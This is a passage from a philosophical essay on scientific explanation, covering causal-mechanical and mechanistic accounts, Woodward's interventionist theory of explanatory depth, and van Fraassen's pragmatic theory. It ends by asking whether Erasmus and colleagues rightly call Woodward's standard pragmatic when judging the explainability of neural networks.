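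The more serious objection is that even a complete trace would leave something out. Woodward points out that almost any arrangement of molecules consistent with the gas's initial pressure, volume and temperature would have led to the same final pressure. The path each molecule took therefore hardly matters, but a record of those paths doesn't show this, or that a container three times as large would have reduced the pressure to a third. The gas laws provide this information with far less detail. The same problem may arise for a complete record of a neural network's arithmetic.

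### Causes that do not touch

Newton's theory of gravity explains the earth's orbit by the pull of the sun, but it describes nothing that travels between them. Taken literally, the CM model implies that Newton explained nothing, which many philosophers won't accept. Salmon replied that a falling object interacts continuously with the gravitational field around it. He added that in Einstein's theory the object follows the local shape of space and time, so its fall is a single undisturbed process and only its stop at the ground needs explaining. This reply uses later physics to make gravity fit the model, but it doesn't show that an astronomer who had only Newton's theory failed to explain the orbit.

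The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is little doubt that people often find explanations by contact particularly satisfying when they leave no gaps. But Hitchcock's billiard balls touch each other, and describing the contact still doesn't show that their motion depends on the momentum and not the chalk. An explanation can therefore satisfy us for a reason that has little to do with how well it shows what the outcome depends on.

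Omissions leave a different kind of gap, because if a man dies from not taking his medicine, no process runs from the untaken pill to his death. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe concludes that omissions are not causes and calls the relation "quasi-causation". Here, it means that the disease caused the death through a real process, and that the medicine, if taken, would have interfered with that process and prevented the death. Dowe treats prevention similarly, since someone who blows up a terrorist's van has no physical connection with an attack that never happens.

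Dowe's main argument is that our intuitions about omissions are inconsistent. Most people would agree that a hospital caused a patient's death by refusing to pay for equipment. Few would say that a man in another country caused the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and drive off a shark. But theories of causation generally treat all such cases alike.

Even if this answer works for causation, it doesn't rescue the view that explaining consists only of tracing processes. Dowe grants that omissions can feature in explanations, and his definition of quasi-causation relies on a counterfactual. Such explanations are common. A doctor who explains a case of paresis by untreated syphilis is citing a lack of treatment. Even the flagpole's shadow is a place that light doesn't reach, so on Dowe's definitions the pole prevents the light from arriving and does not strictly cause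 the shadow.

### How biologists explain with mechanisms

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) start from biology rather than colliding balls. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to an end state. The entities are things such as molecules and cells, and the activities are what these things do, such as binding, bending or opening. Organisation covers where the parts are, which way they face, and the order and speed at which they act. They hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing, with no missing steps, how its mechanism produces it. They accept that some interactions in physics may consist only of exchanging a conserved quantity, but they think this captures little of what biologists know about how one molecule acts on another.

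One of their examples is how a cell makes a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that works only if they are in the right order. That order depends on the order of chemical units called bases in a stretch of DNA. The cell copies this stretch into a molecule called messenger RNA, which goes to a structure called the ribosome. Smaller molecules called transfer RNAs each bring one of twenty kinds of amino acid there. The bases on a transfer RNA form weak hydrogen bonds with matching bases on the messenger RNA, which puts each amino acid in its proper place. Strong chemical bonds then join neighbouring amino acids.

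In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram showing where the cell assembles proteins and where the energy comes from, but nothing in it could put the amino acids in order. Machamer and colleagues call such an incomplete account a sketch. The physicist George Gamow suggested that amino acids fit into differently shaped holes in the DNA, and in 1954 James Watson moved the holes to RNA. Evidence published in 1958 counted against Watson's version. DNA differs greatly between species, but the RNA in their ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, turned out to be very similar, so this RNA was unlikely to have enough different holes to account for so many different proteins.

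Machamer and colleagues say that the false account still made protein synthesis intelligible, because it showed how the cell might have done it. They therefore separate intelligibility from correctness, and they add that what scientists find intelligible varies between fields and periods. Molecular biologists usually stop their descriptions at molecules and chemical bonds and leave the quantum physics of bonding to others. Machamer and colleagues call this stopping "bottoming out". The stopping level depends on a field's interests, so a description may be complete for a biologist but unfinished for a physicist.

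The account gives more information than a list of collisions about how parts work together, but it still needs a way to separate relevant activities from irrelevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver later borrowed parts of Woodward's theory to do this. Even in the original paper, a mechanism supports claims about what would have happened if something had been different, for instance that changing one base in the DNA would have produced a protein that binds more tightly.

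### Is the explanation in the world or in the text?

So far, "explanation" has meant something that people say or write. Salmon came to use the word for the causes themselves, which he said "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Philosophers call this the ontic view, from the Greek for "being". Craver's *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014) defends it by distinguishing four ways of talking about the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. We can say that a lecturer explains the pulse to a class, that the flow of sodium and potassium ions explains it, that a set of equations explains it, or that the lecturer's mental picture of the process explains it. It would be absurd to say that the lecturer and the ions explained the pulse together, so "explain" must have more than one meaning.

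If nobody were there to describe the flow of ions, only the flow itself would remain. Craver thinks this sense of "explanation" lets us say ordinary things that would otherwise sound strange, such as that some phenomena have explanations nobody has found. Other phenomena may be too complex for anyone ever to understand, but he thinks they still have explanations.

Explanations in this sense cannot be good or bad, true or false, or more or less complete. "They just are," Craver writes. He does judge texts, models and lectures by how well they describe the causal structure. A text may name the wrong causes, leave gaps, or include irrelevant details such as a lung cancer patient's yellow fingers. It may also predict without explaining, just as hearing the national anthem lets us predict that a ball game is about to start. The equations for the nerve pulse are accurate, but they don't explain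 how the cell's membrane changes to let the ions through. According to Craver, filling such a gap deepens the explanation and lets us answer more questions about how the outcome would have differed.

On the ontic view, then, neither depth nor satisfaction can be a condition for a phenomenon to have an explanation, because depth is a quality of the text and satisfaction is a reaction to it. This supports Erasmus and colleagues' distinction between explainability and understandability. But if the causes are the explanation, everything with a cause has one, and calling something explainable tells us very little. People who ask for an explanation already assume that there are causes and want an account of them, which can be shallow or deep.

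*Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) rejects the ontic view altogether. It argues that explaining is something people do with representations, and that what they directly explain is a particular representation of a phenomenon within a research programme. Hempel and Oppenheim similarly insist that the explanandum is a sentence. The causes of a burst pipe include everything that contributed to it, down to the molecules. Which of them are relevant depends on whether we ask why the pipe burst at all or why it burst in a heated room. Craver can reply that once we have fixed the question, the answer depends only on the facts. Even so, the causal structure alone doesn't determine what an explanation should include, though this is compatible with his requirement that texts describe real causes.

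## What makes one explanation deeper than another?

All ravens are black, and this bird is a raven, so this bird is black. The deduction is valid, and anyone who counts the generalisation as a law must accept it as a DN explanation, although it hardly explains why the bird is black. According to Saatsi and Pexton, Woodward begins chapter 5 of *Making Things Happen* by comparing this argument with one from a physics textbook. Erasmus and colleagues cite the same part of the book (p. 190) for the phrase "deeper or more satisfying".

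The textbook argument concerns the electric field around a long, straight wire that carries the same charge on every metre of its length. By Coulomb's law, a tiny charge dq produces, at a distance s, a field of strength

> dE = dq / (4πε₀s²)

where ε₀ is a constant. To find the field of the whole wire, a physicist treats each short segment as a tiny charge and adds up the fields. Each segment to the left of the point of interest has a partner to the right, and the parts of their fields that run along the wire cancel. The parts that point straight away from the wire add up to

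> E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per metre and r is the distance from the wire. With a billionth of a coulomb on each metre, the field ten centimetres away is about 180 volts per metre.

Both arguments show that their conclusions were to be expected, so Hempel's model gives no reason to prefer the one about the wire. Woodward thinks they differ in what we can learn from them about other conditions. The derivation for the wire shows that doubling the charge would have doubled the field, and doubling the distance would have halved it. If the wire were replaced with a charged sphere, the same method would give the new field, which falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The derivation also shows that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. We learn nothing from the raven argument about what would have made the bird a different colour. Even a remark about the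 pigment in its feathers would be a better explanation, because it implies that the bird would have been pale without the pigment.

On this view the raven argument doesn't explain the colour at all, even shallowly. Woodward's theory therefore sets both a minimum and a scale. To be an explanation, an argument must let us answer at least one what-if question of the right kind, and the more of them it lets us answer, the deeper it is. Erasmus and colleagues hold that extra depth only makes an explanation preferable, which fits the scale but not the minimum. Whether the minimum is itself pragmatic is a separate question.

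### Changing one thing at a time

Some true answers to what-if questions explain nothing. If the barometer reading had not fallen yesterday, the atmospheric pressure would presumably not have fallen either, and there would have been no storm. This is sensible reasoning, but it works back from the reading to its cause and then forward to the storm. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, excludes it by considering only changes that come about through an intervention. Put simply, an intervention on X, made to find out whether X affects Y, must meet three conditions:

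- The intervention alone accounts for the change in X.
- It affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- It is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path through X.

Someone who turns the barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions, and the weather doesn't change. A gardener testing whether water makes plants taller could easily fail to meet them. If she uses a high-pressure hose, it may damage the plants and so affect their height in another way. If she waters only the sunniest bed, the plants that get more water also get more light. Randomised experiments reduce the second danger by letting chance decide which plants get the water.

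These conditions don't mention people, so a natural event can be an intervention. Nobody has to be able to make the change, and Woodward allows what-if questions about physically impossible changes. But the conditions do mention causes, so they cannot define causation in terms of anything simpler. Woodward accepts this, but he argues that the gardener can test whether water affects height without already knowing the answer, though she has to know about the hose and the sunlight.

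Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, finds the circle informative but thinks Woodward gave up too soon on escaping it. He proposes starting from the complete physical state of the world at one moment, changing only the part in question, and using the laws of physics to work out what follows. Hempel wanted an account of what-if claims before he would rely on them, so he might have found this more acceptable, though it would make the theory depend on laws again.

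Interventions deal with two of the older counterexamples in the same way. Tilting a board where a flagpole's shadow falls can lengthen the shadow, but it won't make the pole taller. If John Jones stops taking his wife's birth control pills, he still won't become pregnant.

### Explaining without laws

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give explanations a standard form:

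> X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ
>
> Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)
>
> Therefore: Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The Xs are the explanatory factors, such as the charge on the wire and the distance from it. The first line gives their actual values, the second is a generalisation that relates them to Y, and the third gives the actual value of Y, which follows from the first two. This resembles Hempel's schema, but the generalisation doesn't have to be a law. The stated values must be at least approximately true, and the generalisation must be invariant under at least some interventions that change Y. A generalisation is invariant under an intervention if it still holds when the intervention takes place, and so gives the right new value of Y.

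Woodward's example of a generalisation that fails the test is "all the coins in my pocket are dimes". To pass, it would have to remain true when someone put a different coin in the pocket, but a penny put there would not become a dime. The fact that it would remain true through any change in the weather is irrelevant.

Suppose that, for one plant, each extra litre of water over the season adds two centimetres of height and each extra gram of fertiliser adds one. The plant grew to 25 centimetres with ten litres and five grams, so with twelve litres it would have grown to 29. No biologist would call this relationship a law, since it fails for other plants, and for this one if the gardener gives it all the water on the last day. But within limits it correctly describes how changing the amounts would change the plant's height, so Hitchcock and Woodward count it as explanatory, though only barely.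 Mendel's law of segregation can be explanatory by the same standard, whether or not its exceptions prevent it from being a law. Woodward (2000) also holds that some laws don't explain, because they don't relate changes in one thing to changes in another. "All ravens are black" would have this fault even if it were a law.

### A ball falls on Mars

Since a generalisation can be invariant under many interventions or few, invariance also provides a scale of depth. Galileo's law of free fall is a good starting point. In metres and seconds, it is

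> h = 4.9t²

By the law of free fall, a ball that falls 20 metres takes √(20/4.9), or about 2.0 seconds. The law is explanatory by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard because it also shows that a fall of five metres would have taken about one second.

Newton's laws imply that a ball near the surface of a planet of mass M and radius R accelerates at GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant. This gives the time as

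> t = √(2hR²/GM)

The table compares the two for a 20-metre fall, ignoring air resistance. The last two planets are imaginary.

| Planet | Mass (10²⁴ kg) | Radius (km) | Galileo's law | Newton's laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5.97 | 6,371 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Mars | 0.642 | 3,390 | 2.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Earth with twice the mass | 11.94 | 6,371 | 2.0 s | 1.4 s |
| Earth with twice the radius | 5.97 | 12,742 | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |

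Galileo's law gives two seconds in every row because nothing in it represents the planet. Adding a separate law for Mars, h = 1.86t², would correct the second row. But the two laws wouldn't explain why their coefficients differ, or predict how long the ball would take to fall on an unmeasured planet. Newton's laws include variables for the planet's mass and radius, which Galileo's law leaves as unstated background conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward think that turning such conditions into variables may be the most fundamental way to make an explanation deeper, since explaining something means showing what it depends on.

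They describe several other ways, and the ball can illustrate most of them. A generalisation may cover the same changes more accurately. The earth's gravity varies slightly with latitude, so the fall takes 2.022 seconds at the equator and 2.017 at the poles. A generalisation may also cover larger changes. If the ball fell from 6,371 kilometres up, Galileo's law would give a time of 19 minutes. The correct figure, from Newton's laws, is nearly 35 minutes, because gravity at that height is only a quarter as strong as at the surface.

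Hitchcock and Woodward also require a generalisation to hold for all values close to the actual ones. A mathematician could write a formula that agrees with Galileo's law at exactly 20, 30 and 40 metres and fails at every height in between. It would give a few correct answers, but Hitchcock and Woodward deny that it would explain anything. A generalisation is also better if it holds however someone brings the change about. The rule about the plant would improve in this respect if it used the amount of water for each week instead of the season's total.

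We can't measure depth by counting the questions an explanation answers, because Galileo's law already answers infinitely many, one for each height. Newton's laws are deeper because they answer all of those questions at least as accurately, and others too. Often, though, neither of two explanations covers everything the other does with at least the same accuracy. A general theory of plant growth may include many more factors than the gardener's rule but predict the height of her plant less accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that depth has more than one dimension and can conflict with accuracy. Some pairs of explanations may therefore have no overall ranking.

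### Breadth, history and abstraction

Newton's laws also apply to more things than Galileo's, including moons and planets. Philip Kitcher thinks this kind of breadth is what matters. In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989), he argues that science helps us understand nature by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument, which reduces the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Kitcher agrees with Hitchcock and Woodward about Newton and Galileo, but disagrees with them about cases where a generalisation applies to more systems without giving us more information about any one of them.

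Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans and the other in a single species of snail. If the generalisations about each circuit hold under the same interventions, Hitchcock and Woodward see no difference in depth. Kitcher's theory seems to favour the generalisations about the more widespread circuit. Similarly, joining Galileo's law to the gas laws with the word "and" would produce a law that applies to both balls and gases, but we would learn nothing new from it about what determines the time of a fall.

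This example also answers a question that Hempel and Oppenheim raised in a footnote but could not settle. One can derive Galileo's law from Newton's laws, at least approximately, or from the combined law, but only the first derivation explains it. Newton's laws show that the law of falling would have been different if the earth had been heavier, whereas the combined law doesn't show what Galileo's law depends on.

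Hitchcock and Woodward raise a further difficulty for Kitcher. He denies that birth control pills explain why John Jones, who takes them, isn't pregnant, because Jones's sex gives a more unified explanation that covers all men. If a more unified rival disqualifies an explanation, then Galileo's law stopped explaining anything once Newton's laws were known. If the rival only makes the explanation shallower, then the pills do explain why Jones isn't pregnant, though not very deeply. Kitcher could perhaps reply that Newton's laws keep Galileo's derivation as a special case, while the explanation by sex makes no use of the pills. But then his answer would depend on whether a factor belongs in the explanation, and unification alone may not settle that.

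David Lewis held instead that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, so a fuller history is a better explanation. For the falling ball, we could add who dropped it and why. Hitchcock and Woodward don't object to a longer history, but they point out that each causal claim in Lewis's original theory answers only one what-if question, such as what would have happened if the ball hadn't been dropped. To learn how the fall time would have varied with the height, we need the generalisation that relates them, which Lewis did not regard as part of the explanation.

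In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens begins with the causal influences that physics describes and then removes most of them. He calls the procedure kairetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, he starts with a deduction of the event from premises that follow the actual course of its causes. He then deletes each premise that the deduction doesn't need and weakens the others as far as possible while they still imply the event. The remaining premises describe what made a difference. If a baseball breaks a window, the explanation needs only the fact that the ball had more momentum than the glass could withstand, not its exact momentum. The exact figure becomes relevant again if we ask why the glass broke into those particular pieces.

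Without a limit, this procedure would end with a list of everything that could have broken the window, such as a ball or a sonic boom. Strevens prevents this by requiring that the possible causes covered by a premise be similar in their basic physics. He therefore ranks some explanations differently from Hitchcock and Woodward. For example, ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall, whether the animals are lions and zebras or spiders and flies. These pairs have little in common physically, so Strevens considers the equations rather shallow on their own. He thinks that ecologists who use them take for granted a more detailed explanation of how each pair interacts. In Hitchcock and Woodward's theory, physical variety among the animals doesn't count against the equations.

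Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, argues that leaving such details in the background improves an explanation. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, goes further, arguing that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than those within it. The laws of heat, for example, could hold in worlds where matter obeyed different microscopic laws, and he counts this extra generality as depth. Hitchcock and Woodward would say that the laws of heat merely apply to more systems. But Weslake's generality does seem to tell us how the same gas would behave if its molecules obeyed other laws, which is a what-if question. Nobody could intervene to change those laws, though, so it matters whether all what-if questions must concern interventions.

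### When nobody could intervene

Saatsi and Pexton think that some need not. Their example is Kleiber's law, under which the energy an animal uses at rest is proportional to its body mass raised to the power ¾. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another therefore uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. One model derives the exponent from three assumptions about the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry resources through an organism: they reach every part of the body, their smallest branches are the same size in all organisms, and they waste as little energy as possible. The resulting exponent is d/(d+1), where d is the number of dimensions in which the organism extends. It is ¾ in three dimensions and would be ⅔ for an effectively flat organism.

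Saatsi and Pexton acknowledge that biologists still dispute the model. If it is correct, it shows how the result would have differed under other conditions, just as the derivation of the field around the wire does. Yet no one could change the number of dimensions to alter the law, and it seems odd to call that number a cause.

Hitchcock and Woodward had already allowed for such cases. They mention the argument that planets can have stable orbits only because space has three dimensions, and they suggest that every explanation answers what-if questions, while only causal explanations answer them by describing interventions. This keeps the central idea but makes bad explanations harder to rule out. For example, a pendulum with twice the period, in the same gravity, would have to be four times as long. That correctly answers a what-if question, but the period doesn't explain the length.

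Saatsi and Pexton respond by treating single facts and regularities differently. To explain the length of one pendulum, we need its causes. To explain a regularity, they think any objective information about how it would have differed can be enough. In their example, many containers each hold the same amount of gas at 10 °C. Their volumes are inversely proportional to their pressures, and the ideal gas law seems to explain this. But if some of the containers are rigid, changing the pressure inside them would not change their volume. Someone who thinks explanations must involve interventions would have to say that the law fails to explain the pattern because of a fact about the container walls, which seems hard to believe.

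Another of Saatsi and Pexton's examples is less convincing. They think the pendulum formula explains why, among pendulums with a period of one second, length is proportional to the strength of gravity. Such a pendulum would be about 25 centimetres long on Earth and about 4 centimetres on the Moon. But the pattern may exist only because we picked out pendulums with that period. Saatsi and Pexton also admit that they have no full account of why regularities should differ from single facts. The safest conclusion is that some what-if questions are not about causes, but that we still need interventions to rule out the period as an explanation of the pendulum's length.

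### Does more detail always win?

When a driver presses the accelerator, the car speeds up. One explanation relates the pedal's position to the car's speed, and another describes every part of the engine. The second answers every question the first does, and also shows what would have happened if a fuel line had been blocked. It is therefore deeper, if depth is measured by how many what-if questions an explanation answers. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this reasoning always favours the more detailed account, so every explanation in biology or economics would be less deep than one in physics. Woodward himself thinks the less detailed explanation is sometimes better, and scientists often act as if this were so.

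The objection applies only to detailed accounts that show how the details matter, and a bare record of every molecule's path doesn't show this. The objection also doesn't show that Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth wrongly, because they could accept that the account of the engine is deeper but deny that the deepest explanation is always the best one to give. They would then need another reason for preferring the simpler explanation when it is better.

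Woodward has suggested that a cause should be "proportional" to its effect, with no more detail than the effect requires. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "The card was red" seems to explain this better than "the card was scarlet", because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. Franklin-Hall replies that whether an explanation is proportional depends on which alternatives we compare the cause with. If we compare scarlet with all other colours, "the card was scarlet" wrongly implies that the pigeon would have ignored crimson. But if we compare scarlet only with cyan, a greenish blue, the pigeon would peck at scarlet and not at cyan, so "the card was scarlet" is as proportional as "the card was red".

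An explanation should not have to cover every way the effect could have come about. That requirement would correctly rank red above scarlet, but it would rank a list of alternatives above red. The pigeon might also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with an electrode, so the best explanation would be that the card was red or that one of these other things happened. By the same standard, an ecologist who blamed foxes for a shortage of rabbits should have said that foxes, floods, hunters, influenza or an earthquake caused it. No scientist explains anything this way, and we learn very little from such a list about what actually happened.

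Franklin-Hall also considers the requirement that the relation between cause and effect hold under a wide range of background conditions. This at first favours the shorter explanation. Red cards need light, and food may need moving air to carry its smell, so the long list depends on more conditions than the red card does. But we can write those conditions into the list. The cause then becomes the fact that the pigeon was in one of the complete sets of circumstances in which it would peck. This covers every possibility and holds under any background conditions, but it is about as informative as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive power.

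The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later reply from Woodward, in a 2021 paper, that avoids the search for a perfect cause. He asks whether the details still make a difference to what we are explaining once we know the less detailed facts. For example, once we know the temperature and volume of a fixed amount of gas, the paths of its molecules hardly matter to the pressure, so we would answer most what-if questions about those paths with "no difference".

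This seems the best of the replies, although it has limits. It works only when the less detailed facts make the others irrelevant, which is only approximately true for gases. It also depends on what is being explained. To explain why the gas law fails at high pressure, we need to mention the size of the molecules and the forces between them. The encyclopedia mentions a similar dispute about cancer. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the particular chemicals in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. But each chemical accounts for only some of the cases, so smoking may well be the better explanation of why smokers as a group develop more lung cancer.

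The reply also doesn't settle which descriptions we should compare. Woodward counts anything that can take at least two values as a variable, so the long list of ways to make a pigeon peck qualified as a candidate explanation. Hall raised a similar question in 2006 and suggested that each variable should describe a definite part of the system at a definite time, though he expected this to leave many choices open. Franklin-Hall discusses two stricter rules. One is to admit only properties that mark real divisions in nature, but she suspects that philosophers would copy the list of such properties from the sciences. The other, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can already control. We would then favour explaining someone's behaviour by what another person said to her over explaining it by the state of her neurons, because we can control what we say far more easily than we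 can adjust her neurons. If Campbell is right, inventing a better electrode could change the best explanation of her behaviour, even though nothing about her had changed.

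## Must an explanation satisfy its audience to be an explanation?

Campbell's proposal lets people's powers and interests affect which explanation is best. Some philosophers go further and make the audience part of what an explanation is. In 1953 Richard Braithwaite described an explanation as an answer to a why-question that gives "some intellectual satisfaction". Salmon complains that Braithwaite never analysed this satisfaction or said what makes an answer proper. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, gives a detailed account of why-questions and their answers in which the feeling of satisfaction plays no part.

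### Why this rather than that

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and people can ask different why-questions in the same words. Someone at a power station points to a bent piece of metal and asks, "Why is this conductor warped?" To know which question this is, we need to know three things:

- The topic is the statement that the questioner wants explained, here that this conductor is warped.
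- The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped rather than the one beside it, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape.
- The relevance relation is the kind of reason the questioner wants. It might be the events that led to the warping, such as moisture condensing in a switch. It might be a standing condition, such as a strong magnetic field. The questioner may even think that the conductor is meant to be that shape and want to know what the shape is for.

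If P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation, a direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer claims that P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A bears relation R to P and X. The word "because" adds only the last claim. It doesn't commit the speaker to a law, a cause or a claim about what would have happened, unless the questioner asked for that kind of reason.

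The theory also shows when it is reasonable to refuse to explain something. If Peter and Paul both have paresis, nobody can say why Peter rather than Paul has it. If physicists accept that nothing determines when a particular atom decays, they can reject the question of why it decayed at noon rather than one o'clock.

Van Fraassen is less confident about what makes one answer better than another. He considers how probable the answer is given accepted theory, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. An answer can favour the topic without making it likely. In one of his invented cases, ten outcomes each start with a probability of 9.9 percent. The answer lowers the probability of the outcome that occurred to 9 percent, but it lowers each of the other nine to about 0.001 percent, so the outcome that occurred is now far more probable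 than any of the others.

He borrows an example of competing answers from Nancy Cartwright. A university admits a smaller share of women than of men, so "because she is a woman" looks like a good answer to why Janet was not admitted. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. "Because she applied to history" is the better answer, since once we know her department, her sex makes no difference to her chances.

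An explanation has to satisfy Janet's request for information, roughly as a number satisfies an equation. It can do so even if it makes her furious, because none of these tests measures how pleased she is with the answer. The theory is still pragmatic in the audience sense, because the questioner's interests determine what she is asking and the beliefs of the people in the conversation determine how they should judge the answer.

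### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen tells a story to show how far this dependence goes. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow is about to spoil tea on the terrace. His host, the Chevalier, explains that he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The tower's height explains the length of its shadow just as the flagpole's does.

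That night a housemaid tells the guest another story. The tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In this conversation, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower. If so, the flagpole explains its shadow because of what people are usually interested in, rather than because of a direction in nature, and a different interest can reverse the explanation.

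The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the obvious response, which several critics have made. If the maid is right, the Chevalier's desire for a long shadow explains the tower's height, and the shadow itself does not. Woodward's interventionist account supports this. If someone had sloped the terrace in 1950 so that the shadow fell further, the tower would have stayed at 175 feet, but if the Chevalier had changed his mind before 1930, he might have built a lower one. The guest has learned why the shadow is long and why the tower is high, but neither explanation uses the shadow to explain the tower.

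The warped conductor is a better example for van Fraassen. Two people can agree on the topic and the contrast class, yet one may want the cause of the warping while the other wants its function. But a defender of the older theories can reply that they are asking two different questions in the same words. Hempel's model can accept that one audience wants to know why starlight bends near the sun and another doesn't care. A problem for the model would be a case where we had stated exactly what we wanted explained, and whether some facts explained it still depended on who was asking.

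### Could the stars explain a death?

Kitcher and Salmon argued in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory allows far too many such cases. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) describes Kitcher and Salmon's example, in which someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. The relevance relation is "astral influence", the supposed power of the stars and planets over people's lives. A true description of the sky on that day then seems to count as a relevant answer, and if astrological theory predicts the date, the answer even favours it over the alternatives. The same method works for any two true statements, because we can define a relation that holds between them and ask for a reason of that kind. Under van Fraassen's theory, almost anything could therefore explain almost anything.

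Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen had already ruled this out. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and he used context only to select among the factors that accepted science recognises. No accepted theory includes astral influence, so we should reject the question about Kennedy.

They illustrate the point with a study in which only one person in a group developed lung cancer. Asked why, Jane, whose medical theory counts smoking as relevant, says that the patient smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick says that smoking has nothing to do with it. If he learned this from a tarot reader, he has no right to reject the question and can say at most that he doesn't know the answer. If he has a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, he may reject it. So the theory of explanation doesn't let people choose any relevance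 relation they like.

This reply saves the theory from absurdity but makes it much less informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists sometimes agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything. They want to know what makes a factor relevant, and it doesn't help to tell them that a factor is relevant if accepted science treats it as relevant. There may be no better theory, though, in which case this is a poor reason to reject van Fraassen's.

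Van Fraassen's view of science creates a further problem for him. He holds that science aims at theories that correctly describe what we can observe, and that explaining is one use of such theories. Kitcher and Salmon argue that if he restricts the relevance relation enough to exclude astrology, he must admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, which he denies.

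Lloyd and Anderson think he can avoid this, because even someone who believes in objective relevance can discover it only by consulting current science. Both sides will therefore accept and reject the same explanations in practice. This is a convincing account of how we find out what is relevant, but it doesn't follow that being relevant is nothing more than being counted as relevant by current science. Smoking caused lung cancer before any medical theory linked the two, and doctors who thought it irrelevant were overlooking the explanation of many of their patients' deaths. Hempel and Oppenheim had a similar reason for requiring the explanans to be true.

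### The act and the answer

Peter Achinstein's theory, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, starts from what people do when they explain. A speaker explains something by saying words intended to make a question understandable. The speaker intends to do this by letting the listener know that the words express a correct answer. The answer also has to follow the listener's implicit instructions. When the lights go out at home and someone asks why, she probably wants to get them back on, so answering with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, would be inappropriate. Achinstein also doesn't think that "186,000 miles per second" explains the speed of light to most people, because the number is too large to mean anything to them. It would help to say that light could travel seven and a half times around the earth in a second.

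Achinstein ties explaining to understanding more closely than van Fraassen does, but his definition requires only that the speaker intend to produce understanding. By that definition, a teacher whose class doesn't understand her has still explained the lesson, though unsuccessfully. Achinstein may also be answering a different question from Hempel's. He describes the act of explaining, whereas Hempel wanted to know what makes the content of an explanation correct.

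Hempel and Salmon never denied that the audience matters to the act of explaining. Einstein's general theory of relativity explains why light from a distant star bends as it passes the sun. A physicist may find this explanation illuminating, while someone with no mathematics finds it unintelligible. Hempel and Salmon would say that the explanation is equally correct in both cases and that only the second listener needs a different presentation.

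To make this division precise, Salmon adopted the philosopher Peter Railton's idea of an ideal text that contains everything relevant to why an event happened. Nobody recites the whole text, but a statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about what the text contains. We learn a little about the ideal text for the ink on the carpet from "A knee hit the table," and more from an account of the forces on the bottle. An audience's interests determine which parts of the text are worth mentioning, but not what it contains.

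Audiences sometimes want something that no explanation could give them. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, mentions a grieving person who asks why someone they loved has died. The person may already know the full medical explanation and need sympathy instead. It would be strange to conclude from their distress that medicine hasn't explained the death.

Salmon also describes wondering how an airliner could have flipped onto its back in a crash at Denver. Turbulence from another plane could have done it, and so could ice on only one wing. Either possibility was enough to remove his puzzlement, although he didn't yet know what had happened. Someone can therefore stop being puzzled without having the correct explanation, and may still be dissatisfied after getting it.

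The distinction between the act and the answer is easy to misuse, however. Hempel treated the problems about relevance and direction as merely pragmatic. On this view, an argument that derives a flagpole's height from its shadow is an explanation, but one that nobody wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply perfectly cogent but says that few philosophers found it adequate, and almost everyone who tried to improve on Hempel's model accepted the counterexamples as genuine. By calling them pragmatic, Hempel set aside evidence that his model had left something out.

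### Is Woodward's standard pragmatic?

Erasmus and colleagues may be making the same mistake. They concede that Woodward's theory could help with the problem of relevance, yet they dismiss its demand for something "deeper or more satisfying" as pragmatic.

The theory is pragmatic in the usefulness sense, because it connects explanation with control. But Hempel connected explanation with prediction, which is also useful. If a connection with human goals disqualified a standard, Erasmus and colleagues would have to give up the DN model, which they use to argue that the outputs of neural networks are explainable. Their objection therefore works only if the theory is pragmatic in the audience sense.

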